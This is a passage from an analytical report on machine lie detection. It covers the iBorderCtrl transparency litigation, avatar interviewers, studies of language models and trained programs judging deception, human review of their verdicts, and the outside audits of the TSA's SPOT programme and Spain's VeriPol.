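Breyer, a German digital rights activist who later became a member of the European Parliament, had asked in November 2018 for the files on the project's authorisation and the reports that the consortium had since delivered. EU law gives the public a right to such documents, but an agency must refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest justifies releasing them. The Research Executive Agency used the commercial exception to withhold most of the reports, and Breyer sued in March 2019.

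In December 2021 the General Court gave him a partial victory.

| Documents | The agency's decision | The General Court's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Files on the project's authorisation | No decision | The agency should have examined the request |
| Document on the ethics adviser | Refused | Breyer was entitled to full access |
| Two ethics reports and a legal and ethical review | Refused | He was entitled to partial access |
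| Technical requirements and system design | Refused | He was entitled to partial access |
| Data collection specifications and two communication plans | Partly released | He was entitled to wider access |
| Quality plan and four progress reports | Refused | The refusal was lawful |

The last row matters most for judging whether the tool worked. The quality plan set out the criteria and procedures for judging the project's results, and the progress reports described its technical performance over the first two years. The court accepted that competitors could benefit from the know-how in these documents. But without them, outsiders cannot see what standard the consortium set for its lie detector or how close the detector came to meeting it.

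The court also let the agency decide which passages to release. Breyer says he then received many documents with considerable redactions. He says the subjects still withheld include the risks of false positives, discrimination and stigmatisation, and the measures planned to address them. He is a party to the dispute and a fierce opponent of the technology, but his account fits the court's distinction between general discussion of ethics and information about the specific tools.

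The court recognised a public interest in an informed, democratic debate about whether such technologies are desirable and deserve public money. Campaigners welcomed this part of the judgment in EDRi's *European court supports transparency in risky EU border tech experiments*. But the court thought this debate could rely on the results that EU-funded researchers have to publish. It reasoned that iBorderCtrl was only research, and that Breyer had not claimed that the pilot tests violated participants' rights.

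This reasoning is weak in practice because publishing the results could not reveal the error rate if nobody measured it in the trials, as the commissioner's answer implied. The published accuracy figures came from the developers. Breyer says that the only scientific assessments of the technology were by researchers at Manchester Metropolitan University, who had patented it and were selling it through a company. The European Commission said that independent experts had confirmed the project's scientific assumptions, but refused to release their evaluation. The three-year project was also due to end in August 2019, more than two years before the judgment, so any debate would come too late to affect the spending.

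The Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal in September 2023. But it found two errors in the General Court's reasoning, according to *Breyer Case*, a summary by the law firm DeBandt. The General Court had suggested that access for EU institutions and national governments helped to satisfy the public interest. The Court of Justice pointed out that such access is confidential and doesn't inform the public. The General Court had also relied on the researchers' legal duty to respect fundamental rights. The Court of Justice held that this duty does not prove that nobody has violated those rights, and cannot justify withholding documents that would let someone check. Neither error changed the outcome, because the Court of Justice thought the General Court's other reasons were sufficient.

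In *Breyer's lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*, Patrick Breyer nevertheless argues from the case that agencies may withhold only the tools and technologies developed in a project, that results are not automatically trade secrets, and that the public can request documents while research is still under way. DeBandt is more cautious and sees the ruling as a first step towards recognising an overriding public interest. The gain for outside reviewers is limited, because they can obtain a general discussion of whether lie detection at borders is ethical but not the error rates, and the safeguards against errors, that they need to audit a particular tool. The EU could solve much of this problem by making publication of both a condition of its grants.

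Breyer removed the redactions from a communication plan and published it on his website. In the hidden passages, the consortium acknowledged that using the technology at borders would require a new law. It planned to encourage such reforms by contacting members of parliament, the Commission and border authorities. Breyer calls this lobbying with research funds. A publicly funded consortium may reasonably explain its work to lawmakers, but voters have an interest in knowing that it also hopes to change the law. The General Court ruled that much of the withheld promotional material was not commercially sensitive. It also criticised Breyer for publishing the plan before the judgment and made him pay the costs of submitting the plan to the court.

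The EU kept funding this kind of research after iBorderCtrl ended. According to Breyer, a follow-up project called TRESSPASS also tested ways to assess a traveller's sincerity. The EU has since adopted its AI Act, which regulates such tools.

### AVATAR and earlier border trials

The University of Arizona's AVATAR also uses a computer-generated officer, but relies on different signals. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik describe it as a lie detector based on eye tracking, and O'Shea and colleagues say avatar interviewers tend to use the voice or skin conductance. These signals measure arousal, so, as with the polygraph, it is hard to tell lies from fear.

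The Arizona researchers tried harder than the iBorderCtrl team to make lying feel real. They assigned participants to be guilty or innocent, had the guilty ones commit the mock crime themselves, and promised large cash bonuses to those whom professional interviewers judged truthful. One series of experiments ended with an attempt to smuggle a simulated bomb past the avatar. O'Shea and colleagues concluded that the experiments together suggest an avatar can provoke reactions that help reveal deception, although the participants knew the bomb was harmless.

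The researchers tested AVATAR outside the laboratory on the southern border of the United States, and in 2012 they tried an early version with border guards from several EU countries. Members of the team later commercialised the system. In 2011 the UK Border Agency ran its own trial at an immigration desk, with software that looked for stress, anxiety and deception in ordinary and thermal images of the face. According to Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, little was known by 2019 about the outcome of any of these trials. Without those outcomes, outsiders cannot compare AVATAR's accuracy on real travellers with its results in the laboratory, or tell whether border agencies lost interest because of errors, cost or something else.

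Britain's Department for Work and Pensions handled a similar experiment better. It tested a voice-based lie detector over three years at a cost of £2.4 million and concluded that the tool was not useful, which gave other agencies a reason not to repeat the experiment.

### What people tell an avatar

A computer-generated interviewer may be useful even if it can't detect lies, because people may tell it things they wouldn't write on a form. The National Center for Credibility Assessment tested this on army volunteers. An instructor attached polygraph sensors to them and told them a digital avatar would interview them. The volunteers were significantly more likely to disclose alcohol use and mental health problems to the avatar than on a questionnaire, according to the Military.com article *Future Polygraphs May Be Conducted by Robots*. They disclosed drug use and criminal charges about equally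 often in both formats.

The results described in the article do not support its conclusion that computers may be able to conduct and analyse polygraph tests as well as any human. They show what people chose to reveal, which doesn't depend on whether the software can recognise a lie. The avatar was also compared with a questionnaire, so the results can't show that it gets more out of people than a human interviewer would.

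The avatar may not have caused the difference. If the volunteers wore sensors only for the interview, some may have been more open because they thought the sensors would expose a lie. A fair test would randomly assign people to a form, a human or an avatar, with sensors for half of each group. It would also need real applicants, who have more to lose by admitting a drinking problem than army volunteers in a study.

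If the effect is real, an avatar could make pre-clearance interviews more thorough and more consistent, since it asks everyone the same questions in the same tone. That is probably part of the appeal of the avatar in DCSA's May 2025 slide. But applicants who confide in a friendly avatar may forget that an investigator will read their answers, and people might be less willing to seek treatment if they expect a disclosure about mental health to count against them. The agency should therefore tell applicants before the interview who will see their answers.

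### SensAI Gateway

Companies are still offering automated interviewers to border agencies in 2026. SensAI Veritas, which already sold a tool for assessing interviews, has launched SensAI Gateway for checkpoints, according to Biometric Update's *SensAI Veritas expands security screening platform with real-time risk analysis*. A conversational AI program asks questions while an ordinary camera records the person's face. The company says it can measure changes in blood flow and heart rate variability, and that its algorithms interpret these as possible signs of deception or concealed information. It suggests using Gateway for immigration control and to screen prison visitors, airport staff and airline crews.

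The company presents the results as prompts for further investigation, not as evidence of lying. Rafi Kaminer, its founder and chief executive, says the value of the product "isn't that it decides anything" but that it gives the human decision maker a more complete picture. This is more modest than claiming to detect lies, and border agencies ought to treat the results this way. But the results make the picture more complete only if they are reliable, and Biometric Update notes that nobody has yet established whether the method gives reliable warnings at scale.

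The system also leaves more to the software, and less to the human operator, than Kaminer's description suggests. Gateway can send people to routine clearance or to further assessment, according to rules the customer sets. Whoever writes those rules has much the same influence over errors as whoever set the cutoffs for PCASS, so a border agency that bought the system would need to name the official responsible.

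The company's other new product, SensAI Helm, could help check whether the system works. It connects several checkpoints and provides reports and audit functions. A customer could use those records to compare the share of people flagged at each site. Where guards later searched a bag or verified a document, the customer could also compare the share of warnings that proved correct. By also ordering checks on a random sample of people the system had cleared, the customer could estimate how many liars had passed.

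## Experiments on machine lie detection and the people who rely on it

SensAI Veritas says its product only gives a human decision maker a more complete picture. For the product to help, it has to distinguish lies from truths well enough to be worth consulting, and the person using it has to notice when it is wrong. Researchers have tested both requirements, mostly with volunteers who lied on instruction and judges who were paid a pound or two. Some programs did fairly well in these experiments, but the people who were supposed to correct them did not.

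### A model that usually answered "lie"

*The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) describes 12 studies in which a Google model, gemini-1.5-flash, classified speakers in recordings as lying or truthful. The two communication researchers varied the kind of conversation, its length, the share of liars and the persona, a role such as FBI agent or undergraduate that the model had to play. The choice of persona made no meaningful difference. The studies used more than 19,000 of these AI judges, according to the university's own account, *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025). All of them ran on the same model, so they do not amount to 19,000 independent opinions.

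In one study the model correctly classified 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths, mislabeling the other 80.5% as lies. It was therefore only about five percentage points more likely to label a statement a lie when the statement was a lie than when it was true. A program that ignored the recordings and answered "lie" at random 83% of the time would have done almost as well.

A tendency to answer "lie" can look like skill because overall accuracy depends on who is in the sample:

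accuracy = share of liars × accuracy on lies + share of truthful people × accuracy on truths

| Share of liars in the sample | Accuracy of a model with these error rates | Accuracy of always answering "lie" |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 79% | 90% |
| 50% | 53% | 50% |
| 10% | 26% | 10% |
| 0.1% (10 spies among 10,000 employees) | 20% | 0.1% |

A company that tested such a model mostly on liars could truthfully advertise 79% accuracy. In the workforce of 10,000, the same model would flag eight or nine of the ten spies and about 8,040 loyal employees.

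Markowitz and Levine similarly found that the model's accuracy fell to 15.9% when the share of liars was realistic, on a set of interviews that human judges get right more than 70% of the time. The model did best, at 57.7%, on people describing their feelings about friends, but there its bias ran the other way and it classified 71.7% of the statements as truthful. An agency can't easily correct a bias that changes direction with the subject of the conversation, whereas it could correct a constant one by moving the cutoff.

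### Newer models and specially trained programs

Gemini-1.5-flash is a small, older model. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested four other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, on 700 written statements and transcripts. These came from five published collections of hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony and interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game. Across 39,200 judgments, the models were right 54.6% of the time, about as often as people are. Their accuracy did not change when they could look up passages from academic work on deception.

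The instructions did change how often the models classified statements as deceptive. When Markowitz and Levine told the models to apply the verifiability approach, which holds that liars avoid details someone could check, the models classified 68% of the statements as deceptive. The figure was 12% with truth-default theory, which Levine developed and which holds that people normally assume others are honest. Accuracy varied by only about eight percentage points across all seven theories tested. Rewording a prompt can therefore have the same effect as changing the score at which a statement counts as deceptive, and an official who did so could multiply the number of accusations without realizing that this was a policy decision.

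Other recent models tend to label statements truthful. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) found that o4-mini and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI and R1 from DeepSeek did well on truths and poorly on lies. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) compared models on seven datasets and found that larger ones also tended to answer "truthful" and were not notably more accurate than smaller ones. None of these studies covers the strongest models available in October 2026, which may do better. But up to the time of the studies, general progress in AI had brought little improvement on this task.

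Programs trained specifically to detect lies in text do better. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, combined results from 3,653 such programs and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% where half the statements are lies. Compared with simple statistical methods, large language models, which researchers mostly used without further training, were 1.2 points less accurate, and smaller language models trained on examples of lies were 3.5 points more accurate. A trained person who carefully codes statements by hand with a checklist reaches about 70%, so 25 years of better software have added little accuracy.

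Even 74.4% is probably too high an accuracy to expect from a program facing new people and new questions. Only about a quarter of the 6,136 programs in the wider review had been tested on a separate dataset, and their accuracy was 4.7 points lower on average in those tests. The drop can be much larger in individual studies. Kleinberg, van der Toolen and colleagues (2018), in *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions*, correctly classified more than 80% of participants from what they wrote about their weekend plans, but only 63% in a second sample. When the topic changes as well, accuracy can fall to chance. For example, programs trained to recognise false opinions failed on false intentions.

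Some of the best results are partly due to the datasets. A quarter of the research reports used the same collection of hotel reviews, in which the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid writers. Most of those writers had presumably never seen the hotel, so a program could succeed by detecting that they didn't know it. Markowitz and Levine describe the most favourable recent result for language models, in which Miah and colleagues (2025) achieved nearly 80% on testimony from real trials. But researchers usually infer who lied in those trials from the courts' decisions, so a program may learn to recognise testimony that courts disbelieve. On hotel reviews and opinions about friends, the same team's results were only slightly above chance.

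Low base rates cause further problems. When 90% of the statements belonged to one class, the programs' predicted accuracy was 83.6%, but always giving the more common answer would have been right 90% of the time. In clearance screening, where far more than 90% of people are honest, clearing everyone would be even more accurate but would catch no liars. A single accuracy figure is therefore a poor basis for buying such a tool.

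Loconte and colleagues consider these programs the best method available for judging statements, because unaided people, including professionals, do little better than chance. This is a fair comparison between a program and a person reading the same page. But a clearance investigator can also call a former employer or check a bank record, and a program's advantage over chance doesn't show that it does better than an investigator who makes these checks.

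### What happened when people could change the verdict

In *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020) hoped to offset the weaknesses of people and software by combining them. They collected 1,640 written statements about plans for the coming week. Truthful participants described their own plans. Each liar got another participant's plan, such as attending a brother's wedding, and had to describe it convincingly. A program trained on 80% of the statements classified 69% of the remaining ones correctly.

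The researchers then showed 325 of the remaining statements to people who earned a bonus for every correct judgment. One group judged alone, using a slider from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive). For the other two groups, the slider started at the program's estimate. One of these groups could move it anywhere, and the other could move it by no more than 10 points. The design required about 195 people per group, each judging five statements.

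When the second group was free to overrule the program, accuracy fell to chance. The third group neither improved on the program's accuracy nor lowered it as much, probably because its members could reverse only verdicts that were already close to the middle. The published version, *How humans impair automated deception detection performance* (2021), suggests that truth bias, the tendency to assume that others are honest, led the judges to clear many of the liars the program had caught.

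von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, studied the accusations themselves. They asked 986 people to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, and promised £2 if a reader believed the false one. A program trained on the statements was right 66.9% of the time. It identified 80.8% of the lies but only 52.9% of the truths, so it wrongly accused almost half of the honest writers.

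Another 2,040 people judged one statement each and earned a £0.50 bonus if they were right. They knew that half of all the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer money. Von Schenk and colleagues divided them into four groups of 510. The first group had no algorithm, and the second always saw its prediction. The third could buy the prediction for £0.05. The fourth could also try to buy it, but the experimenters told those who did that it was unavailable and refunded their money.

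Without the algorithm, people made 98 accusations, a rate of 19.2%. The reported accuracy rates imply that 40 of them were right and 58 were wrong. Benke's *AI Increases Lie Accusations, Changing How We Trust and Detect Deception* reports that the accusation rate rose to more than a third when everyone saw the algorithm's prediction. In that group, 13% of judges accused the writer when the prediction was "true" and more than 40% did when it was "false".

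Only 31% of the people who could ask for the algorithm's prediction did so, but 84% of people who received a prediction of "false" made an accusation. If they followed right and wrong predictions equally often, they accused about 68% of the liars and 40% of the honest writers on the algorithm's advice. People without the algorithm accused 16% of the liars and 23% of the honest writers. People who asked for a prediction but were refused one did not accuse significantly more often, so those who asked were not simply more suspicious by nature. Nils Köbis, one of the researchers, has suggested that governments reconsider using such software for asylum decisions at borders.

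In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people ten statements each, about matters such as car accidents and missed deadlines. Participants also saw verdicts from an invented AI, each with a degree of confidence. The AI was right 54% of the time for half of the participants and 89% of the time for the others.

People sensibly followed the accurate AI more closely, but both groups resisted accusations more than acquittals. On a 100-point scale, they moved "deceptive" verdicts an average of 19 points towards truthful and "truthful" verdicts 5 points towards deceptive. They also moved further from accusations that the AI made with high confidence. The measure itself accounts for part of this last pattern, because a judge who ignored the AI and left every slider near the middle would also end up furthest from the most confident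 verdicts. This effect doesn't explain why people resisted accusations more than acquittals.

The National Research Council rated the polygraph on an index from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). On the same index, the accurate AI scored 0.90 alone and 0.76 after people revised its verdicts, so their revisions removed about a third of its advantage over guessing. The poor AI scored 0.54 alone and 0.57 after revision, a difference that could be due to chance. People did much better with the accurate AI than with the poor one, so an agency that insists on human decisions still gains from better software.

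The judges in these experiments were paid volunteers who could lose at most a small bonus by believing a liar. A polygraph examiner or border guard might lose their career for the same mistake, and so could lean towards suspicion. Experience alone is unlikely to make them good at detecting lies. In earlier work that Loconte and colleagues cite, expert judges were right about 59.4% of interview transcripts, compared with 54.7% for lay people and up to 77.3% for a trained program. The most useful replication would test working examiners and border staff on known liars and known truth-tellers, with their usual caseload and supervisors.

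### Automation bias and its opposite

The experiments seem to contradict one another, since people overruled the software too much in some conditions and followed it very closely in others. The term "automation bias" applies only to the second problem, and only when the judge disregards better evidence. A judge who has only a page of text does better by following a program that is right 67% of the time than by trusting an intuition that is right 46% of the time.

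The opposite failure is arbitrary overriding, in which people reject the machine's verdicts for reasons unrelated to whether they are wrong. How often a reviewer disagrees with the software can't distinguish a careful reviewer from an arbitrary one. It is necessary to look separately at the liars and the honest people whom the software has flagged:

odds of lying after review = odds before review × (share of flagged liars who stay flagged ÷ share of flagged truthful people who stay flagged)

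If 10 spies and about 10,000 loyal employees take a test with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, it will flag, on average, 9.5 of the spies and about 500 of the loyal employees. If a review then clears the same share of each flagged group, it has not helped to distinguish spies from loyal employees.

| Reviewer | Spies still flagged | Loyal employees still flagged | Share of those flagged who are spies |
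|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every verdict | 9.5 | 500 | 1.9% |
| Clears half of the people at random | 4.8 | 250 | 1.9% |
| Clears 90% of the loyal employees and 10% of the spies | 8.6 | 50 | about 15% |

A reviewer who decided by coin toss would spare 250 innocent people an investigation, and most of his decisions to clear someone would be correct, because nearly everyone flagged is loyal. For the same reason, a trusting reviewer will look more accurate in screening than trusting judges did in experiments where half the statements were lies. Before an agency can claim that its reviewers catch the software's mistakes, it needs to know what share of the flagged loyal people they clear and what share of the flagged disloyal people they clear.

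### What a human check has to include

The reviewer in the last row of the table needs information that the software lacks. In all three experiments, the judges read the same words that the program had scored (or, in the invented AI's case, supposedly scored), so they could add little except intuition. In an example from Kleinberg and Verschuere, a traveller writes that she will take the London Underground from Stansted Airport, and a reader who knows that the Underground doesn't go there becomes suspicious. A border guard with an airline record or a clearance investigator with a list of past addresses can spot such false statements much more reliably. Markowitz and Levine note that, according to truth-default theory, evidence and confessions are the two best ways to detect a lie, and neither was available in their test of text.

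The order in which a reviewer sees the evidence and the score may also matter. An official who sees the score first may search the file for evidence that supports it. Writing down an assessment of the evidence beforehand gives the official an opinion to compare with the score. Reviewers also need the tool's error rates and the base rate, because without them they may wrongly assume that most people who get a red result are guilty.

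Checking the software's verdicts takes time. The volunteers who worked with the invented AI typically spent 44 seconds on a statement. At the hypothetical border where iBorderCtrl's software would flag 269 of every 1,000 travellers, spending ten minutes on each flagged traveller would take about 45 hours of staff time per 1,000 travellers. A border post without that much staff time would have to let the verdicts stand unchecked or wave flagged travellers through, and so would commit one of the two failures whatever its guards intended.

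Officials must have authority to overrule a program's confident verdicts as well as its doubtful ones. Kleinberg and Verschuere's third group could move a slider only 10 points, which is too little to correct a wrong verdict given with 90% confidence. In an office, the limit is more likely to be a rule that officials must justify clearing a flagged person but not failing one, which puts pressure on them to accept the flag. Commanders who used PCASS faced much the same pressure to act on a red screen. Requiring written reasons for both decisions would at least make them equal work. The Pentagon's description of AI as a "force multiplier" leaves open whether an examiner may sign a report that contradicts the score.

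Feedback is the hardest thing to give reviewers, because agencies seldom find out who lied. Agencies could mix test cases into the normal workload, using recordings of volunteers whose truthfulness is known and attaching wrong machine verdicts to some of them. The results would show whether each reviewer overturns wrong verdicts more often than right ones, which is the purpose of the review, but they would not measure the software's accuracy on real applicants. A reviewer who did no better than chance would need more evidence, more time or a different job, even if the law required a human to be in charge.

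### Who gets the wrong verdicts

An average error rate can hide much higher rates for some groups, and the research on text reveals little about such differences. The meta-analysis by Loconte and colleagues compares programs by their data, their methods and the way researchers tested them, but not by the sex, ethnicity, age or disability of the speakers. In 82% of the research reports, the programs judged statements in English, and signs of lying that a program learns in one language may not apply in another. A program could therefore misjudge applicants who write in a second language, and the pooled accuracy of 74.4% can't show whether this happens.

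The iBorderCtrl experiment with face-scoring software gave a hint of bias against truthful women, but the evidence came from only one truthful woman. The National Research Council's warning about truthful members of stigmatised groups concerned the polygraph. A camera that measures the same bodily reactions could have the same problem, but only a test of the camera would show how large it is.

More is known about human judges. Across the six studies in *Black and White Lies* (605 participants), white participants believed black speakers more often than white speakers, and this tendency was associated with their wish to respond without prejudice. *Autistic Adults May Be Erroneously Perceived as Deceptive and Lacking Credibility* points to a disadvantage for autistic people, because anyone who judges by manner may mistake their honest answers for lies.

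Human review could therefore create a difference in error rates between groups even if the software had none. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of the honest people in each of two groups, and reviewers cleared 80% of those flagged in one group but 40% in the other, then 1% of the honest people in the first group and 3% in the second would remain under suspicion. An audit of the software alone would not detect this difference, so the agency would also have to measure each group's error rate after review.

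Such measurements need far larger samples than most lie detection studies have had. If a tool wrongly flagged 15% of truthful people in one group and 10% in another, researchers would need to test nearly 700 people they knew to be truthful in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The iBorderCtrl experiment had 15 truthful people altogether.

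## Two tools reviewed from outside: airport behaviour detection and VeriPol

Agencies seldom measure their tools' errors in detail unless an outsider presses them. Outsiders have closely examined two screening methods. In the behaviour detection programme of the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), officers scored air travellers by eye against a points list. Spain's National Police used a program called VeriPol to estimate whether a person reporting a robbery had made it up. The American reviewers had the TSA's own data and reported to Congress, but the programme was still running four years after they advised limiting its funding. The Spanish police gave up VeriPol, although its reviewers had almost no data.

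### A points list for nervous travellers

The TSA began testing its Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) programme in 2003 and introduced it at 42 airports in fiscal 2007. By fiscal 2012, about 3,000 officers were working at 176 airports. These figures come from *Aviation Security* (2013), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress.

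Two officers watched the security queue and chatted briefly with passengers. The TSA said an officer needed less than 30 seconds to assess an average person. They gave points for signs of stress, fear or deception, and a passenger whose total reached a threshold had to undergo a pat-down and a bag search. During the search, the officers kept scoring and tried to start a voluntary, informal conversation. The whole procedure took 13 minutes on average. If the total reached a higher threshold, or if the officers found something such as a forged document, they called the police, who could question or arrest the passenger.

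SPOT's scoring method resembles a polygraph score with two cutoffs, but it has no equivalent of the polygraph's comparison questions. Officers compared each passenger with what was normal at that checkpoint, so someone who always fidgets or is afraid of flying could collect points without hiding anything.

Officers also applied the list differently. GAO interviewed 25 officers, and 21 said colleagues could interpret some of the signs differently. Over two years, individual officers at 49 airports referred between 0 and 26 passengers for every 160 hours of work, and at least 76 of the 2,199 officers had no part in any referral. The TSA suggested that airports differ in their passengers, airlines and how readily the police respond. That may explain some of the variation, but the agency could not supply the data to check it.

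### What GAO found in the TSA's evidence

GAO had already concluded in 2010 that the TSA had introduced SPOT across the country without first validating its scientific basis. By then, the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, had hired a contractor to run a validation study, published in April 2011. The study compared 23,265 passengers whom officers at 43 airports had selected by points with 71,589 whom they were supposed to select at random. SPOT was between 4 and 52 times more likely to find a "high-risk" passenger, depending on whether that meant having false documents, having a serious prohibited item or being arrested by police.

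GAO obtained the study's data, repeated parts of the analysis and found that the comparison favoured SPOT, most clearly in the figures for arrests. Suppose six points led to a search and ten to a call to the police (the real thresholds are secret). A passenger selected for nervous behaviour would begin the search with at least six points and need at most four more, while one selected at random would begin with few or none and need up to ten. More of the first group would therefore meet a police officer, which had to happen before anyone could be arrested.

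The officers also knew how each passenger had been chosen, and may have searched the randomly chosen people less carefully because they expected to find nothing. The contractor had trained them to treat both groups alike, but the reasons for the arrests suggest that they did not. Every randomly selected passenger who was arrested had false documents or a prohibited or illegal item. Most of those arrested after a SPOT referral had neither, and the police held them for reasons such as an outstanding warrant, disorderly conduct or being drunk in public, which an officer can notice without being able to detect deception.

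The random selection was also not always random. At one airport, officers called out whatever number came to mind and picked the passenger at that place in the queue. Others left out types of passenger whom local managers thought it unreasonable to search. The contractor visited only 17 of the 43 airports to check for such problems, nine of them in the last two months of the study. The groups also differed by season, with 61% of the random group but only 33% of the SPOT group passing through between July and September.

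GAO called the study inconclusive, and the evidence does not show that SPOT was useless. An officer who watches a queue may well spot some troublemakers, but the wider research gave little reason to expect more. GAO reviewed four meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies, in which people who judged deception from behaviour were right about 54% of the time. It also described a small study of a similar programme at a foreign airport, where security staff followed up a larger share of passengers chosen for their behaviour than of those chosen at random. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the passengers chosen for their behaviour with others of similar physical appearance, and they concluded that it had come largely from profiling.

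The programme led to few arrests. At the 49 airports, officers made about 61,000 referrals in fiscal 2011 and 2012. They called the police about 8,700 times, which led to 365 arrests, or one for every 167 referrals. At 13 minutes per referral, officers spent about 36 hours on searches and conversations for each arrest. The database listed six reasons for arrest, including drugs and undeclared currency but not terrorism. Air marshals had passed on 50 to 60 referrals for investigation of possible links to terrorism, but the TSA rarely learned the outcome of such cases. It also could not count the dangerous passengers its officers had missed.

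The TSA spent $887.6 million on SPOT between fiscal 2007 and 2012. It used the validation study in an analysis of the programme's return on investment. A related analysis, which also assumed that the officers were effective, called for 584 more of them at about $42 million a year.

### A recommendation that the department refused

GAO recommended that the department limit funding for behaviour detection until the TSA had scientifically validated evidence for it. The department refused. It argued that GAO had misread the research literature and had used different statistical techniques from the contractor's, which made GAO's conclusions "misleading". GAO answered that it had repeated the contractor's method exactly before extending it to the full set of referrals.

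The two sides' results on this point were close. The contractor had linked 14 of 41 behavioural signs to at least one high-risk outcome, and GAO's extended analysis linked 18. The main dispute was about the records behind both figures. Officers learned to look for 94 signs and related indicators, but the database accepted only eight behaviours and six signs of deception per passenger, so an officer might have seen a sign and had no room to enter it. GAO had pointed out this weakness in 2010, and the TSA had since improved the database, but the study used the older records.

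GAO cannot order a department to do anything, so it took the matter to Congress. Stephen Lord, the GAO director responsible, presented the findings to a House subcommittee the day after their release (Lord (2013), in *Aviation Security*). Congress did not end the programme, which in 2017 still had some 2,400 officers and cost $186 million, according to BuzzFeed, down from about 3,000 officers and $202 million in fiscal 2012.

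By 2017 the TSA had cut its list to 36 indicators and cited 178 sources in support of them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) checked whether each source was original research, met accepted standards and concerned the indicator it was cited for. Only 20 were original research. Of those, five fell short of the standards and 12 did not concern the relevant indicators. The remaining three sources supported eight indicators, and the TSA had no valid evidence for the other 28.

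The test was strict, because a good review article can be informative without new data. It could show that the TSA had no sound reason to rely on the 28 indicators, but not that they were worthless. The agency had, however, chosen the sources itself, ten years after the rollout. In a later report, GAO found that the TSA had data on the effectiveness of its luggage checks and explosives detection dogs but none on behaviour detection, and again advised it to limit that programme's funding.

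### How VeriPol read a robbery report

Some people in Spain report robberies that never happened, often to claim insurance for a phone. Making such a report is itself a crime there. VeriPol, which the Spanish police introduced in 2018, gave officers a probability that a report of a violent robbery or a bag-snatching was false. In *Applying automatic text-based detection of deceptive language to police reports*, Quijano-Sánchez, Liberatore and colleagues (2018) describe how they built it. One of the four developers worked for the Interior Ministry, which runs the police.

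The developers used 1,122 reports from 2015, of which 534 were labelled true and 588 false. The program first reduced each word to its dictionary form and removed common words such as articles. It also removed the names of provinces and regions, because police in some areas uncover more false reports than police in others, and the developers did not want a place name to count as evidence of lying. It then counted the remaining words, the sentences and the parts of speech.

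Each count entered the model in up to four forms. If a 300-word report contained 12 adverbs, for example, the program could use the number itself (12), whether there were any adverbs (1 for yes), the logarithm (about 2.5) or the share of the text (0.04). After discarding the less useful features, the developers fitted a logistic regression, the same kind of weighted sum that early versions of PolyScore used. They chose a variant called ridge regression, which penalises large weights:

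quantity to minimise = prediction error + λ × (b₁² + b₂² + … + bₖ²)

Each b is the weight of one feature, and a larger λ pushes the weights closer to zero. This reduces the risk of overfitting, which is high when there are many words and only 1,122 texts.

Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025) lists some of the words VeriPol used to classify reports. "Lawyer", "insurance", "helmet", "shoulder", "behind" and "barely" indicated a false report, while "bus", "number plate", "beard" and "centimetre" indicated a true one. VeriPol's developers concluded that honest reports contain more detail.

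VeriPol's developers claimed an accuracy of more than 91%, at least 15% better than police experts on the same reports. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish police plan to extend use of its lie-detector*, VeriPol wrongly classified 5% of the true reports as false and 11% of the false ones as true. In June 2017 the developers tried it in ten police departments. Civio, which places the pilot in Málaga and Murcia, reports that the complainant eventually confessed in 83.54% of the cases VeriPol had identified as false.

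### Why a confession is a weak label

An experienced officer spent two years reviewing and labelling the reports, and VeriPol would have learned any prejudices he had about what a liar sounds like. He also set aside many reports whose classification was uncertain. Like leaving out PCASS's yellow results, excluding these reports probably raised the measured accuracy.

According to Scientific American, all the reports came from closed cases, in which either a court had convicted the thief or the complainant had confessed to inventing the crime. Both groups are unusual, which weakens the evidence. The reports labelled false leave out those by liars who kept to their story and may include those by honest people who confessed under pressure. Confessions after a polygraph have the same problem.

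The true reports have a less obvious problem. The police can usually convict a thief only if someone can identify him. A victim who noticed a beard, a height in centimetres or a number plate can help them do that, but one grabbed from behind by someone in a motorcycle helmet can tell them very little, so that case will probably stay open and never enter the training data as a true report. VeriPol may therefore have learned to distinguish robberies that can be solved from those that can't. The words on Civio's list fit this explanation at least as well as they fit a theory of lying. If it is correct, a real victim attacked from behind would be among the people most likely to come under suspicion.

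VeriPol analysed reports that officers wrote in their own style after listening to complainants, rather than the victims' own words. One officer told AlgorithmWatch that they never make a strict transcription. An officer who doubted a story might have written a shorter report, and that doubt could then have appeared in VeriPol's result as if it were an independent finding. Sheila Queralt, a forensic linguist, said VeriPol simply turned human uncertainty into machine uncertainty.

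The VeriPol pilot has a weakness that GAO had also found in the SPOT study. The police knew whom the program suspected and could question those people harder. To measure VeriPol's contribution, they would have needed to question some randomly chosen complainants just as hard, without knowing which ones the program had flagged.

### How many reports were false?

VeriPol's usefulness also depended on the share of reports that were false. In official statistics, 3.98% of Spanish robbery reports in 2015 were classed as false. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues thought the true share could be much higher because more than 80% of robberies went unsolved, and they gave a rough estimate of 57%. They took that figure from the police department that had been most successful at exposing false reports. It had proved 154 reports false that year, or 57.68% of its total, which implies only about 267 reports.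 A department can reach such a rate through unusual skill, local crime patterns or a readiness to disbelieve people, and a robbery going unsolved doesn't show that the report was false.

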